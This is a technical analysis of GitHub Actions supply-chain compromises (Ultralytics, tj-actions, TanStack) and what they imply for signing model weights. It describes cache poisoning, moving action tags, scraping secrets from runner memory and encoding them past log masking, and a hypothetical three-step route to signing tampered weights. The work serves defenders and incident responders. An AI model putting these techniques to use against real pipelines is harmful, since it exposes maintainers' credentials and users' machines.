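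Khan (2024), in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, showed that an attacker can use this technique, called cache poisoning, to move from a workflow that runs outsiders' code into more privileged workflows, even if the first workflow has no secrets and only read access to the repository. This contradicts the common argument that such workflows are safe. A tool Khan was building to find pwn requests had flagged some of them, and they looked like false alarms at first. By January 2025 GitHub had stopped accepting cache writes after a job ended, but Khan noted that an attacker could still poison the cache while the job was running.

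Making the test job "read-only" didn't protect the cache either. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, an analysis of the attack on the TanStack JavaScript libraries, explains that a job's permissions controlled its access to GitHub's API but not its cache writes. In 2026, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* announced that workflows outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the default branch's cache.

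An infection can pass between jobs in much the same way on a publisher's own machines, which projects can connect to GitHub as *self-hosted runners*. GitHub warns that untrusted code can persistently compromise these runners because they may not start clean for each job. This probably matters more for model weights than for packages, since a lab may prefer to sign very large files on the machines where it produced them. As of September 2025, npm didn't accept self-hosted runners for its token-based publishing. The model-signing command doesn't distinguish between runner types, although the certificate records the type.

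### Actions whose version can change

When a workflow calls an action as `actions/checkout@v4`, the `v4` is a tag, a label attached to one commit in the action's repository. Anyone who can write to that repository may be able to move the tag to a different commit. If someone does, GitHub downloads the new code the next time the workflow runs, even though nobody has edited the workflow file.

GitHub warns that a single compromised action could read all the secrets configured for the repository and might be able to write to the repository. If the job has permission to request an identity token, the action can request one too. Compromising one widely used action can expose many projects at once, as happened when attackers moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025.

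The certificate is little help in detecting this because it records only the commit of the publisher's repository and the version of the workflow file, and both are unchanged. Version 1.7.1 has no field for the actions that the job called, so a publisher would have to work out from the logs which code each action ran.

A workflow can avoid movable tags by naming the action's full commit hash, which identifies one exact version. Many projects still prefer tags because tags bring in fixes automatically. When GitHub made its checkout action safer in 2026, it planned to deliver the change to workflows that used a tag such as `v4`, but maintainers had to upgrade workflows that named an exact commit. Even PyPI's instructions refer to its publishing action by a general version name, `release/v1`, rather than a commit.

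A commit hash fixes an action's own code, but the scripts or container images that some actions download when they run can still change. Mohler (2024), in *Securing GitHub Actions Workflows*, calls these actions "unpinnable".

### A stolen maintainer account

A more direct attack is to log in to GitHub as a maintainer and add a step to `release.yml` or change a script that it runs. GitHub then issues a genuine token for the altered workflow. PyPI warns that, by default, anyone who can commit to a repository without restriction can also modify its publishing workflow, for example so that it starts on a different event. With automated signing, the publisher does not have to guard a signing key or a shared mailbox, but the security of the signature depends on every account that can change the release code.

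This attack usually leaves more evidence than a poisoned cache. The certificate contains the commit hash, so an investigator can look up which version of the repository the job used and which account added the change. This evidence doesn't protect a user who checks only the identity, because the edit doesn't change the workflow's address.

The attacker may also put an altered `release.yml` on a new branch and run it there. The signing identity would then end in the new branch's name, so a user who expects `@refs/heads/main` would reject the signature, but a user who gives GitHub's command only the repository would accept it. PyPI matches a token against the repository, the workflow's filename and, if the project has specified one, the environment, so using a different branch doesn't by itself prevent publication there.

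### Publishing with the same permission

The attacker still has to distribute the signed file, and for software packages the token permission often allows that too. PyPI introduced *trusted publishing* in April 2023 so that projects could upload releases without storing a password or a long-lived upload token (PyPI, *Introducing Trusted Publishers*, 2023). npm made its version generally available in July 2025.

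A project's maintainers first tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish for it. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes how the job then requests an identity token from GitHub and sends it to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's claims with the settings of every project that uses trusted publishing. If any match, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes and covers all the matching projects.

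Signing and publishing normally use separate identity tokens, because each token specifies an audience, the service that should receive it. But a workflow needs only one permission to request both. PyPI states that a workflow with this permission can request a token for any audience, so malicious code in the release job can get one for Fulcio and another for the registry. The code can then sign a malicious package and publish it under the project's name.

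On npm, the attacker may not have to arrange the signature. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) notes that npm's publishing program adds the provenance attestation by default. npm limits this to public packages from public repositories, which includes most open-source software. A malicious release published this way would carry the same kind of attestation as earlier genuine releases.

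Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, wrote in guidance for package registries that they must not rely only on the subject, issuer and audience claims, because for many identity providers those don't contain enough information about the source. npm and PyPI also check the workflow's filename. But when one workflow calls another, npm checks the calling workflow's filename, while Fulcio takes the signing identity from the called workflow. The registry's settings and the certificate can therefore name different files for the same release.

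Trusted publishing is still safer than a stored upload token, which a thief can use until somebody revokes it. With trusted publishing, an attacker has to run code in the right job or use a captured token within minutes. PyPI nevertheless tells projects to treat a trusted publisher like an upload token, and to let only code they would trust with such a token start it. Projects also have to review their trusted publishers when a maintainer leaves, because removing someone from a PyPI project doesn't remove the publishers that person registered.

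Model weights reach users through hubs more often than through package registries, so the last step of the attack may differ. An identity token that Fulcio accepts doesn't by itself give access to Heron's page on a hub. But if the release job also uploads the weights, it needs a credential for the hub, and malicious code in the job could probably use that credential. If a lab signs in one job and uploads by hand from a separate account, the attacker would have to break into both the job and the account.

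## The Ultralytics release compromise of December 2024

Ultralytics makes YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images, and publishes `ultralytics`, a Python package for training and running them. The package had almost 60 million downloads by December 2024, according to the security company ReversingLabs. That month an attacker released four malicious versions. The project's own release workflow built and published 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with genuine attestations. The attacker uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old API token, without attestations.

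### 4 December: from a branch name to a release

Ultralytics automated much of its repository's upkeep with a bot account, UltralyticsAssistant, and its own action. A workflow called `format.yml` used this action to tidy up incoming pull requests. The workflow ran on the `pull_request_target` trigger, so an outsider could start it while it had access to the project's secrets. The action then inserted the name of the outsider's branch into a shell command. Khan, who had published the research on cache poisoning that spring, reported an injection flaw in the action on 14 August 2024. Ultralytics fixed it the same day and reintroduced it ten days later, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

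In the same timeline, the attack begins at 22:28 UTC on 3 December, when an account named jiwuwgknvm started experimenting with it. On 4 December another account, openimbot, opened two draft pull requests, at 19:33 and 19:57, whose branch names contained commands to download and run a script. The attacker soon deleted the evidence, but GitGuardian, a company that scans public GitHub commits for leaked secrets, still had copies of some of it. GitGuardian believes only the first pull request triggered the attack, because the script for the second never reached GitHub. The company places the attack between 19:57 and 20:32, slightly later than Snyk's times suggest.

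The attacker's script, copied from Khan's published demonstration, searched the runner's memory for the build cache credentials and sent them to an outside address. William Woodruff, an engineering director at Trail of Bits who had worked on PyPI's attestations, investigated the incident as it unfolded. His *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (2025) lists what the attacker took: the cache credential, the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, an access token for the bot, and a PyPI API token that the project no longer used.

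The cache credential worked for six hours, even after the job had ended. The attacker used it to poison the cache of Python libraries that the release workflow restored. That workflow ran whenever someone pushed a change to the repository, but it published only if the push came from Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive. Someone using the bot account, presumably the attacker, removed this condition. At 20:50 a push from the bot started a release, and a minute later version 8.3.41 was on PyPI.

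GitGuardian notes that the attacker did not directly exploit write access to the repository. This is true of the malicious code, which the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), confirms was in the PyPI files but not in the public repository. But removing the condition on releases was an edit to the repository, and anyone reviewing the workflow's history could have seen the change.

The added code ran when a user created a YOLO model. It downloaded XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, and left it running in the background.

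### 5 December: a repair that carried the same code

The miner was easy to notice. Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's machines, detected the mining and suspended some users' accounts. The first complaint about a suspension came three hours after the release. At 05:34 on 5 December, a developer reported that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. Other users found their processors running at full load. Version 8.3.41 was removed from PyPI at 09:15.

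At 12:46 Jocher's account started the release of 8.3.42. According to ReversingLabs, Ultralytics intended this version as the safe replacement, but it contained the same malicious code, presumably because the cache was still poisoned. The attacker no longer needed the bot account, because someone entitled to make releases had started the genuine workflow, which then signed the malicious package. The package stayed online for an hour. Ultralytics published a clean version, 8.3.43, later that day.

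### 7 December: the token nobody revoked

Ultralytics fixed the flaw in its workflow but did not revoke the old PyPI token. The token may have dated from before the project switched to trusted publishing, and PyPI lets a project use tokens alongside trusted publishing. At 01:41 on 7 December the attacker used the token to upload 8.3.45 without going through GitHub, and 8.3.46 followed at 02:27. Khan warned publicly at 04:00 that both were malicious, but they stayed online for another six hours.

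| Version | Online (UTC) | Time online | Route to PyPI | Attestations | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 Dec 20:51 to 5 Dec 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Release workflow, started by the bot | Valid | Mined Monero |
| 8.3.42 | 5 Dec 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | Release workflow, started by the chief executive's account | Valid | Mined Monero |
| 8.3.45 | 7 Dec 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Old API token | None | Sent the machine's environment variables to the attacker |
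| 8.3.46 | 7 Dec 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Old API token | None | Mined Monero |

It is unclear how many people installed these versions. Open Source Watch reported that the package has had more than 260,000 downloads in a day after a new release, but that isn't a count of downloads of the malicious versions.

The evidence for 8.3.45 is better. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, which kept the first 100 requests to each address and let anyone who knew the address read them. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) read these requests for *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, a HiddenLayer analysis. The first data arrived 51 seconds after the release appeared, and the address for Linux machines was full 43 seconds later. Each infected machine sent two requests, so the 100 Linux requests came from about 50 machines. Of those requests, 44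 came from GitHub Actions jobs, as did 50 of the 96 that remained at the macOS address.

Within a minute or so, an attack on one project's pipeline had reached other projects' pipelines. Environment variables in these pipelines often include passwords and tokens. Woodruff concluded that everyone had been lucky because the attacker did something "relatively harmless and noisy". That describes the miner well, but version 8.3.45 was quieter and could have led to further thefts.

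### What an automatic check would have accepted

In practice, no installer checked the attestations. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), published three weeks before the attack, explains that PyPI verified attestations on receipt but pip, the standard installer, did not verify them. The table shows what different rules would have done if a user's software had applied them before installing.

| Rule | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
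|---|---|---|
| Ignore attestations, as pip did | Accept | Accept |
| Verify an attestation if there is one | Accept | Accept |
| Require a valid attestation from the project's own repository and workflow | Accept | Refuse |
| Require the same publisher as in the version installed before | Accept | Refuse, if that version had an attestation |
| Compare the packaged code with the public repository | Refuse | Refuse |

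No signature verification rule would have blocked versions 8.3.41 or 8.3.42. Their attestations named the correct repository and workflow, and the files matched their hashes because the job signed them after the malicious code had been added. Only inspecting the contents would have exposed the two versions, as a developer did on the morning of 5 December by comparing the code on PyPI with the code on GitHub.

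Whether the software accepts 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 depends on how it treats a missing attestation. If it verifies only the attestations it finds, the attacker can get past it by supplying none. But software that required one from every package would have been unusable in 2024. PyPI's standard publishing action began producing attestations by default only on 29 October, and *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reported that 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages offered them.

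A workable rule therefore needs a record of what each project did before. Trail of Bits proposed that installers record a package's signing identity the first time they encounter it, and stop if a later version has a different identity or none. A lock file, which lists the exact package versions a project uses, can hold this record. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes how Python's standard lock file can store the repository and workflow that published each package. If those details disappear when someone updates the file, a reviewer can see that something may be wrong.

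Such checks are still rare. Neither pip nor the newer installer uv compares these identities before installing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 package managers would detect a compromised repository inserting malicious code into packages. Only two verified the integrity of everything they downloaded.

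In November 2026, PyPI added warnings to project pages for releases whose provenance looks unusual or conflicts with the project's history (PyPI, 2026). Version 8.3.45 would presumably have triggered the one called "Loss of Provenance". People who install the package from the command line or through a CI job won't see these warnings.

### How the investigators narrowed the search

The attestations for 8.3.41 would have let it pass a check, but they also helped investigators work out how it was compromised. When users first reported the miner, an attacker might have stolen a PyPI password or token and uploaded a file made elsewhere, slipped code into the repository, or tampered with the build. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes how its staff, volunteers and outside researchers used Sigstore's log and the attestations to rule out an upload with a stolen password or token. The release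 had come through the project's GitHub workflow, so the malicious code was either in the source or added during the build.

The attestations also pointed to an exact version of the source, and the malicious code wasn't in the public repository, which left the build as the place where it was added. Khan identified the poisoned cache, and Woodruff used the signed timestamps and the source reference to corroborate this. Ee Durbin, a PyPI administrator, published the upload times from the registry's internal records.

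Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestation and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a direct upload. Schulz and colleagues left open whether the attacker had stolen a token or taken over Jocher's whole PyPI account. PyPI traced the uploads to the unrevoked token. Woodruff notes that Sigstore's log had publicly recorded the attacker's activity in the workflow releases, whereas investigators had to reconstruct the token uploads from a mix of public and private records.

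(Accounts of the incident differ on one point. Nesbitt (2026), in *github actions security in python packages*, has the workflow uploading 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a stored token. PyPI and Woodruff both say it used trusted publishing, which fits the valid attestations, and Nesbitt's later survey of registries also describes those attestations.)

Trail of Bits had predicted that incident responders would be among the first to benefit from attestations, and Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, cites Ultralytics as a case in which they did. Both helped build or promote the system, but the record supports them. Attestations sped up the diagnosis, but not soon enough to prevent the second malicious release. The log entry for 8.3.41 had been public since the previous evening, yet Ultralytics ran the same workflow again seven hours after the developer reported that the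 package and the repository differed. Responders could use the log to identify which workflow to suspect, but they had to understand cache poisoning to find the cause.

### The claim that the attacker bypassed signing

In his security advisory, Jocher called the incident "a sophisticated supply chain attack that bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff disputed both claims in the GitHub discussion, which Gooding quotes. The workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them, so the attacker had not bypassed provenance signing. The attack was also not sophisticated in most respects, since it used a ready-made script and a type of injection that researchers had publicly documented since at least 2021.

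PyPI wrote on its blog, "No security flaw in PyPI was used to execute this attack." In *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, Gooding (2024) presents this as a direct rebuttal of Jocher's claim.

Woodruff and PyPI are right about the mechanism, which affects the remedy. If someone had broken the signing system, every package that relied on it would have been in doubt. Here the signing system worked, and Ultralytics had to repair its workflow and revoke its credentials. But a user who took a valid attestation to mean the package was safe would still have been misled, as Khan had warned earlier in the year.

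PyPI found two things to improve on its side. It opened a discussion about API tokens that sit unused while a project releases through trusted publishing, because long disuse suggests that the project could revoke them. It also considered warning projects that run their release job in a GitHub environment but haven't told PyPI to require that environment. Investigators noticed this gap, though it made no difference to the attack. PyPI also expected attacks like the token uploads to become less effective once installers record where each package should come from, but that would not have affected the workflow releases.

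Ultralytics also changed its pipeline. The release notes for the second version after the attack, copied in *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*, describe separate jobs for checking, building and publishing. This separation protects the token but not the files that the build job passes to the publishing job.

### No malicious model, and what that means for signed weights

Some press coverage described the attack as a compromise of the model. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reported that a threat actor had compromised versions of YOLO11. A commenter in one of the affected projects had also noted that scanners on Hugging Face were flagging several Ultralytics models as malicious.

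Schulz and colleagues examined the flagged models and concluded that the warnings were false alarms. The model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when someone loads the file, so scanners check for suspicious ones. Here they had flagged `getattr`, a common Python function that attackers sometimes misuse. The models used it legitimately, to fetch part of the object-detection code. The attacker had changed only Python code, and HiddenLayer found no sign that the attacker had used a malicious model file.

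The case is therefore direct evidence about a package, and applying it to model weights is an inference. The attacker's code was already altering files in the release job. If that job had also signed a file of weights with the model-signing tool, the code could have altered the weights before they were signed, and `model_signing verify` would have accepted them.

Publishers of weights have one advantage over publishers of packages because weights normally exist before the release begins. The release job builds a package from source code, so there is no earlier finished package to compare it with. If a publisher records the hash of its weights at the end of training, on a machine that the release workflow can't reach, it can check whether the job signed the same file.

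Users would probably be worse off, though. They discovered the Ultralytics attack because the miner overloaded their processors and the package didn't match the public source code. Altered weights need not use any extra computing power, and there is no readable source to compare them with. But changing a model's behaviour usefully takes more skill than adding a few lines that download a miner. The Ultralytics attacker never tried to, so the case offers no evidence of how often an attacker with this access would.

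Signed weights also would not have protected anyone from the attack that happened. In version 8.3.41, the code that creates a YOLO model started the miner. That code uses a weights file called `yolo11n.pt` by default. A user could have verified a genuine signature on that file and still started the miner by loading it.

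## The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

Three months after the Ultralytics attack, which compromised a single project, an attacker altered an action that thousands of projects call from their workflows. Those projects ran the attacker's code without any change to their own repositories. The action, `tj-actions/changed-files`, lists the files changed by a commit or pull request. On 14 March 2025 it began printing projects' secrets in their build logs. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack to a token stolen in December 2024 from SpotBugs, a project that makes a bug-finding tool for Java code.

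### A chain of stolen tokens

Each step depended on a *personal access token*, a credential that a GitHub user creates to let software act with that user's access. On 28 November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer who was having trouble with a workflow gave it one as a stored secret. The workflow ran on the `pull_request_target` trigger. At 02:39 UTC on 6 December, an outsider opened a pull request that altered a build script. The workflow ran the altered script, which gave the attacker the maintainer's token.

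The attacker apparently did not use the token until 10:50 on the morning of 11 March 2025, when they used it to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, the account pushed a branch containing a new workflow and deleted the branch within a second. GitHub had already started the workflow, which encrypted the repository's secrets so that only the attacker could read them and saved them for download. The secrets included the token of another maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a project that makes code-review tools.

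With the reviewdog maintainer's token, the attacker moved the `v1` tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` to a malicious commit at 18:42 and moved it back at 20:31. One of the changed-files project's workflows called `tj-actions/eslint-changed-files`, which called `reviewdog/action-setup@v1`. According to Gil and colleagues, the workflow ran the malicious code and exposed the token of the project's bot account, which could write to the changed-files repository.

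The evidence for the SpotBugs steps is good. The maintainer who owned the first stolen token confirmed to Gil and colleagues that the December pull request had leaked it, and another check with SpotBugs confirmed the invitation. The reviewdog maintainer's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-qmg3-hpqr-gqvc* (2025), gives the same times for the altered `v1` tag.

The link between reviewdog and the bot's token is less certain. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) called it likely because the changed-files project depended on the reviewdog action and the two compromises happened at about the same time. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, says only that the reviewdog compromise "potentially enabled" the later one. Gil and colleagues treat the link as confirmed. They are probably right, since the altered action would have exposed this kind of token, but the published evidence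 is mainly the dependency and the timing.

Early accounts were also wrong about how the attacker got into the reviewdog project. The attacker had compromised an existing member's account, as Wiz reported on 21 March, but investigators had first suspected the project's automatic invitations, which gave contributors write access. Kurmi (2025), in *Maintainers’ Guide*, which OpenSSF published that June, still presents the invitation as the way in.

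### Coinbase as the first target

The attacker used changed-files to target Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, before attacking everyone who used it. Coinbase maintains agentkit, an open-source framework that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. On 7 March, four days before the attacker returned to SpotBugs, a Coinbase maintainer added a workflow to agentkit that called changed-files by the tag `v39`.

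On 12 March one of the attacker's accounts copied agentkit and two other Coinbase repositories. It also copied changed-files and practised creating and deleting tags in the copy, including `v39`. Wiz found a malicious changed-files commit containing code that looked specifically for Coinbase's repository, as did Gil and colleagues. The agentkit workflow log shows that the workflow downloaded and ran this commit at 15:10 on 14 March.

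The job had write access to the repository, and the attacker obtained a token with that access. Coinbase nevertheless describes the attack as unsuccessful, because it damaged neither agentkit nor any other Coinbase asset. After receiving a security report, a maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37. Twenty minutes later, the attacker moved the changed-files tags for all users.

This is strong evidence that Coinbase was a target before the wider attack, though the attacker may have had other targets. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker had been watching for a valuable project to start using changed-files, which would explain the three-month delay. They cannot explain why someone who had been so careful then launched an attack bound to attract attention.

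### Secrets in public logs

At 16:57 on 14 March, the attacker pointed the version tags of changed-files at one malicious commit. Sharma (2025) wrote in the first public report, *Harden-Runner detection*, that most of the tags had moved and that all versions appeared to be affected. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 tags. Projects that had stayed on an old version for safety therefore got the same malicious code as those on the newest.

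The runner, the program that runs a GitHub job, keeps the job's secrets in memory to pass to the steps that need them. The altered action searched this memory, picked out the values marked as secret and printed them in the build log. It could therefore obtain secrets meant for other steps. The Ultralytics attacker had also searched a runner's memory, and attackers used the technique again in 2026.

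GitHub tries to hide secrets in logs, mostly by looking for exact matches. The malicious code encoded the secrets twice before printing them, so the filter missed them. Logs on public repositories are public, so anyone who recognised the encoding could recover the secrets.

Sharma's company, StepSecurity, makes a tool that monitors what runners do. The tool detected the attack because the altered action downloaded its memory-reading script from an address that the workflow did not normally contact. The malicious reviewdog action contained its own script, so it did not need to download one. Nobody disclosed that compromise until researchers looked for the origin of the changed-files attack, days after the tag had returned to normal.

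GitHub temporarily removed changed-files and then restored it without the malicious code. CISA told organisations to check every use of the action from the start of 12 March to noon on 15 March and to replace any secrets they found exposed. This period was longer than the mass attack.

### Why 23,000 repositories became 218

Reports of the attack usually say that about 23,000 repositories used the action. That is a count of projects that could have been affected. Endor Labs, a software-security company, looked for public repositories that had actually leaked something and found 218. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives the steps of the count, and GitGuardian made a similar count of its own:

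| Stage of the count | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action | 5,416 repositories | About 14,000 repositories, from six months of commits |
| Ran it during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflows |
| Leaked secrets or showed signs of the attack | 218 repositories | 276 runs |

The two companies' totals differ because they searched in different ways, but both fall sharply at the same points. Most projects didn't run the relevant workflow during the attack, which lasted less than a day. Some that did had pinned the action to a commit, or ran it before the attacker moved the tags. In GitGuardian's data, 30% of the workflow changes that mentioned changed-files pinned it. The malicious code sometimes ran but found nothing to print, as in 15 of GitGuardian's 276 runs.

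The true number of leaks is probably somewhat higher than 218. GitGuardian found that maintainers had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, following security advice, and outsiders can't inspect private repositories. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* quotes a much larger figure from Palo Alto Networks, nearly 160,000, but this is no better as a measure of damage. It counts projects three steps away from `reviewdog/action-setup` in a dependency tree, whether or not they ran malicious code.

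### What the leak means for keyless signing

Gil and colleagues, Wiz, and CISA do not report any misuse of keyless signing in this attack. Stiliadis (2025), in *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, had no evidence that anyone had tampered with the affected projects' packages or containers. The attacker stole stored secrets, so any lesson about signatures on packages or model weights is an inference.

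Part of that lesson supports keyless signing. GitGuardian found 603 secrets in the logs, of which 466, or 77%, were temporary tokens that GitHub had created for the job. The share is high partly because GitHub gives every job one of these tokens, even in a project that stores no secrets. The tokens expire when the job ends, or after 24 hours at most, so someone who found one in a log the next day could not use it. Identity tokens and Fulcio certificates become useless just as quickly.

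Long-lived credentials are much more dangerous to print in a log. CISA's list of exposed secrets includes private RSA keys, which projects can use for signing, though CISA doesn't say what these were for. If a publisher had stored its model-signing key in an affected job on a public repository, anyone reading the log could have copied the key. The stolen SpotBugs token still worked 95 days after the theft. Kurmi advises maintainers to replace stored credentials with short-lived tokens wherever they can.

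The short lifetimes helped because the attacker printed the secrets to the log and would have had to collect them later. But malicious code can also use a token while the job is still running. In a job with the `id-token: write` permission, the altered action could have requested an identity token, obtained a certificate and signed a file within seconds, without needing the log.

The attacker may have had this opportunity at Coinbase, because the agentkit job ran with the `write-all` setting, which should include permission to request identity tokens. Nothing suggests that the attacker tried to obtain a certificate there, and it would have named `changelog.yml`, so a user who expected the project's release workflow would have rejected it.

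### A model release that calls the action

Suppose Example Lab's release job for its Heron model uses changed-files to see which configuration files have changed, so it can run the right tests. The same job then signs the model and uses a stored token to upload it to a hub. The job therefore has permission to request an identity token from its first step to its last. This arrangement isn't unusual. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* offers maintainers a sample workflow that builds a program and signs its provenance attestation with the same permissions throughout.

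A maintainer starts the release at 18:00 UTC on 14 March 2025. If the workflow calls `tj-actions/changed-files@v45`, GitHub looks up the tag, finds the malicious commit and runs it. The code that the attacker actually used would have printed the hub token in Heron's log. A version written for signing could have done this instead:

1. It requests an identity token for Sigstore. GitHub issues one that names `release.yml` on Heron's main branch.
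2. It exchanges the token for a certificate and signs a folder of altered weights.
3. It uploads the folder and signature to Heron's page, using the hub token it found in memory.

A user who runs `model_signing verify` with the correct identity and provider would accept the altered model.

If the workflow instead calls changed-files by the full hash of a commit that a maintainer reviewed in February, GitHub downloads that commit wherever the tags now point, and the release goes ahead safely. Few projects do this. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 6.3% of 382 workflows pinned at least one action to a commit. Among the Python workflows, the group most relevant to machine learning, the share was 2.7%. In August 2025, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators make workflows fail if they use an unpinned action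 (GitHub, 2025).

### What the pin misses

A pinned action may call another action by tag. Suppose Heron's job also uses `reviewdog/action-typos`, pinned to a commit, to check the spelling of the model's description, and the release runs at 19:00 on 11 March. GitHub fetches the commit that Example Lab chose, but the code in that commit calls `reviewdog/action-setup@v1`, and at that hour `v1` points to the malicious commit. The malicious code runs in Heron's release job with the same permission to request an identity token, even though every action in Heron's own workflow file is pinned.

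OSV's advisory warned about this, listing five other reviewdog actions, including `action-typos`, as compromised "regardless of version or pinning method". Attackers probably stole the changed-files project's bot token through a nested call of this kind.

It was already well known that a pinned action could still bring in outside code that changes. Palo Alto Networks' *Unpinnable Actions* (2023) examined the 1,000 most popular actions on GitHub's marketplace and found that 32% could do this. Among popular open-source projects that pinned their actions, 67% had pinned at least one of these. BoostSecurity suggests choosing a different action, asking the maintainer to pin the nested parts, or making a private copy and pinning them there. GitHub has since planned a way to lock nested actions as well.

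Pinning also depends on choosing a safe commit. In their advisory for changed-files, OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), the maintainers told anyone who had pinned the malicious commit to replace it, because restoring the tags would not help them. A project could have pinned that commit by accepting an update at the wrong moment. GitHub can also display a commit from a fork under the original repository's address, and the attacker used this to hide the malicious reviewdog code. GitHub therefore tells users to check that a commit belongs to the action's own repository before pinning it. Its Dependabot service, which warns projects about vulnerable dependencies, doesn't send alerts for actions pinned by hash, so a team that pins has to watch for security advisories some other way.

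## Malicious releases with valid signatures in 2026

Attackers in three 2026 incidents used the signing identities of the projects they broke into, unlike the tj-actions attacker. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript packages from the project's own release job, with attestations that passed verification. Attackers also used the signing identities of Red Hat in June and the AsyncAPI project in July. They got in by different routes, and users checking the signatures would not have had the same result each time.

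### From a pull request to TanStack's release job

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Its maintainers release packages from GitHub Actions through npm's trusted publishing. The attacker combined a privileged pull-request workflow, a shared cache and a release job that could request an identity token. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the project published the same day, gives the times in UTC:

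| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker forks the TanStack Router repository and names the fork `configuration`, which keeps it out of searches for forks |
| 11 May, 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build" |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds a malicious file. A workflow that measures package sizes builds the pull request's code and runs the file |
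| 11:29 | The same job saves a 1.1 GB package cache, now poisoned, under the label that the release workflow will look up |
| 11:31 | The attacker resets the pull request to match the main branch, closes it and deletes the branch |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts a release run |
| 19:16 | The maintainer merges another fix, which starts a second run |
| 19:20:39 | Malware in the first run begins publishing |
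| 19:20:47 | The first run ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | Malware in the second run publishes another version of each package |
| 19:26:20 | The second run ends in failure |

TanStack had taken some precautions. Its ordinary pull-request workflow never ran, because it was waiting for a maintainer's approval. The size-measuring workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which skips that approval. Its author had seen the danger and put the build in a separate job, with a comment that the job should stay untrusted and read-only, but read-only permissions did not protect the cache.

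After 11:31 the pull request showed no changed files. The poisoned cache went unused for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer took a routine action.

When TanStack wrote the postmortem, it had not yet confirmed from the logs that the size-measuring workflow had called GitHub's cache action. The cache entry's label and timing make this very likely. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), treats the cache poisoning as established.

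### Two failed runs and 84 published versions

The tests failed in both runs, so GitHub skipped the publishing step. But malware had entered the job with the restored cache. It took an identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm. The attacker had copied the memory-searching script from the tj-actions attack, including the comment crediting its source.

In the TanStack attack, the release job already had permission to publish, and nobody stole an npm token or edited the release workflow. One repository released all 42 compromised packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports developers' complaint that a compromised workflow can obtain credentials for every package tied to its repository. A lab that signs a family of models from one workflow would presumably face the same risk.

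*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the attestation of one malicious package. It lists the repository `TanStack/router`, the workflow file `release.yml`, the main branch, a GitHub-hosted runner and the run's URL. All of these details are correct, so a user who compared each one with its expected value would have accepted the package.

The malware also contained code to exchange a stolen identity token for a Fulcio certificate and produce an attestation for an infected package. The tj-actions code had no such function. The same kind of certificate can sign a model's manifest, which suggests that an attacker could adapt the code to models mainly by changing what it signs.

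Anyone who opened the run's web address could have seen that the run had failed. SLSA, the project behind a graded standard for build systems, notes that the usual verification tools do not check this. `model_signing verify` does not check it either. SLSA argues that an alert on packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. That seems right, since the first run failed eight seconds after the first malicious packages appeared and more than five minutes before the second batch. SLSA also suggests that the alert could have shortened the exposure by hours, which is harder to support because the maintainers were already responding by 20:00.

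TanStack admits that the attacker's code happened to break the tests, and that a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outside. It puts the delay at about 20 minutes, but its timeline places the public report at around 19:50, 29 minutes after the first batch and 24 minutes after the second. The postmortem also credits two people with the discovery, Kurmi of StepSecurity and the GitHub user carlini, who opened the public issue with a full technical description. They may have found the attack independently. The response was fast, and an hourly run of rekor-monitor might well have been slower.

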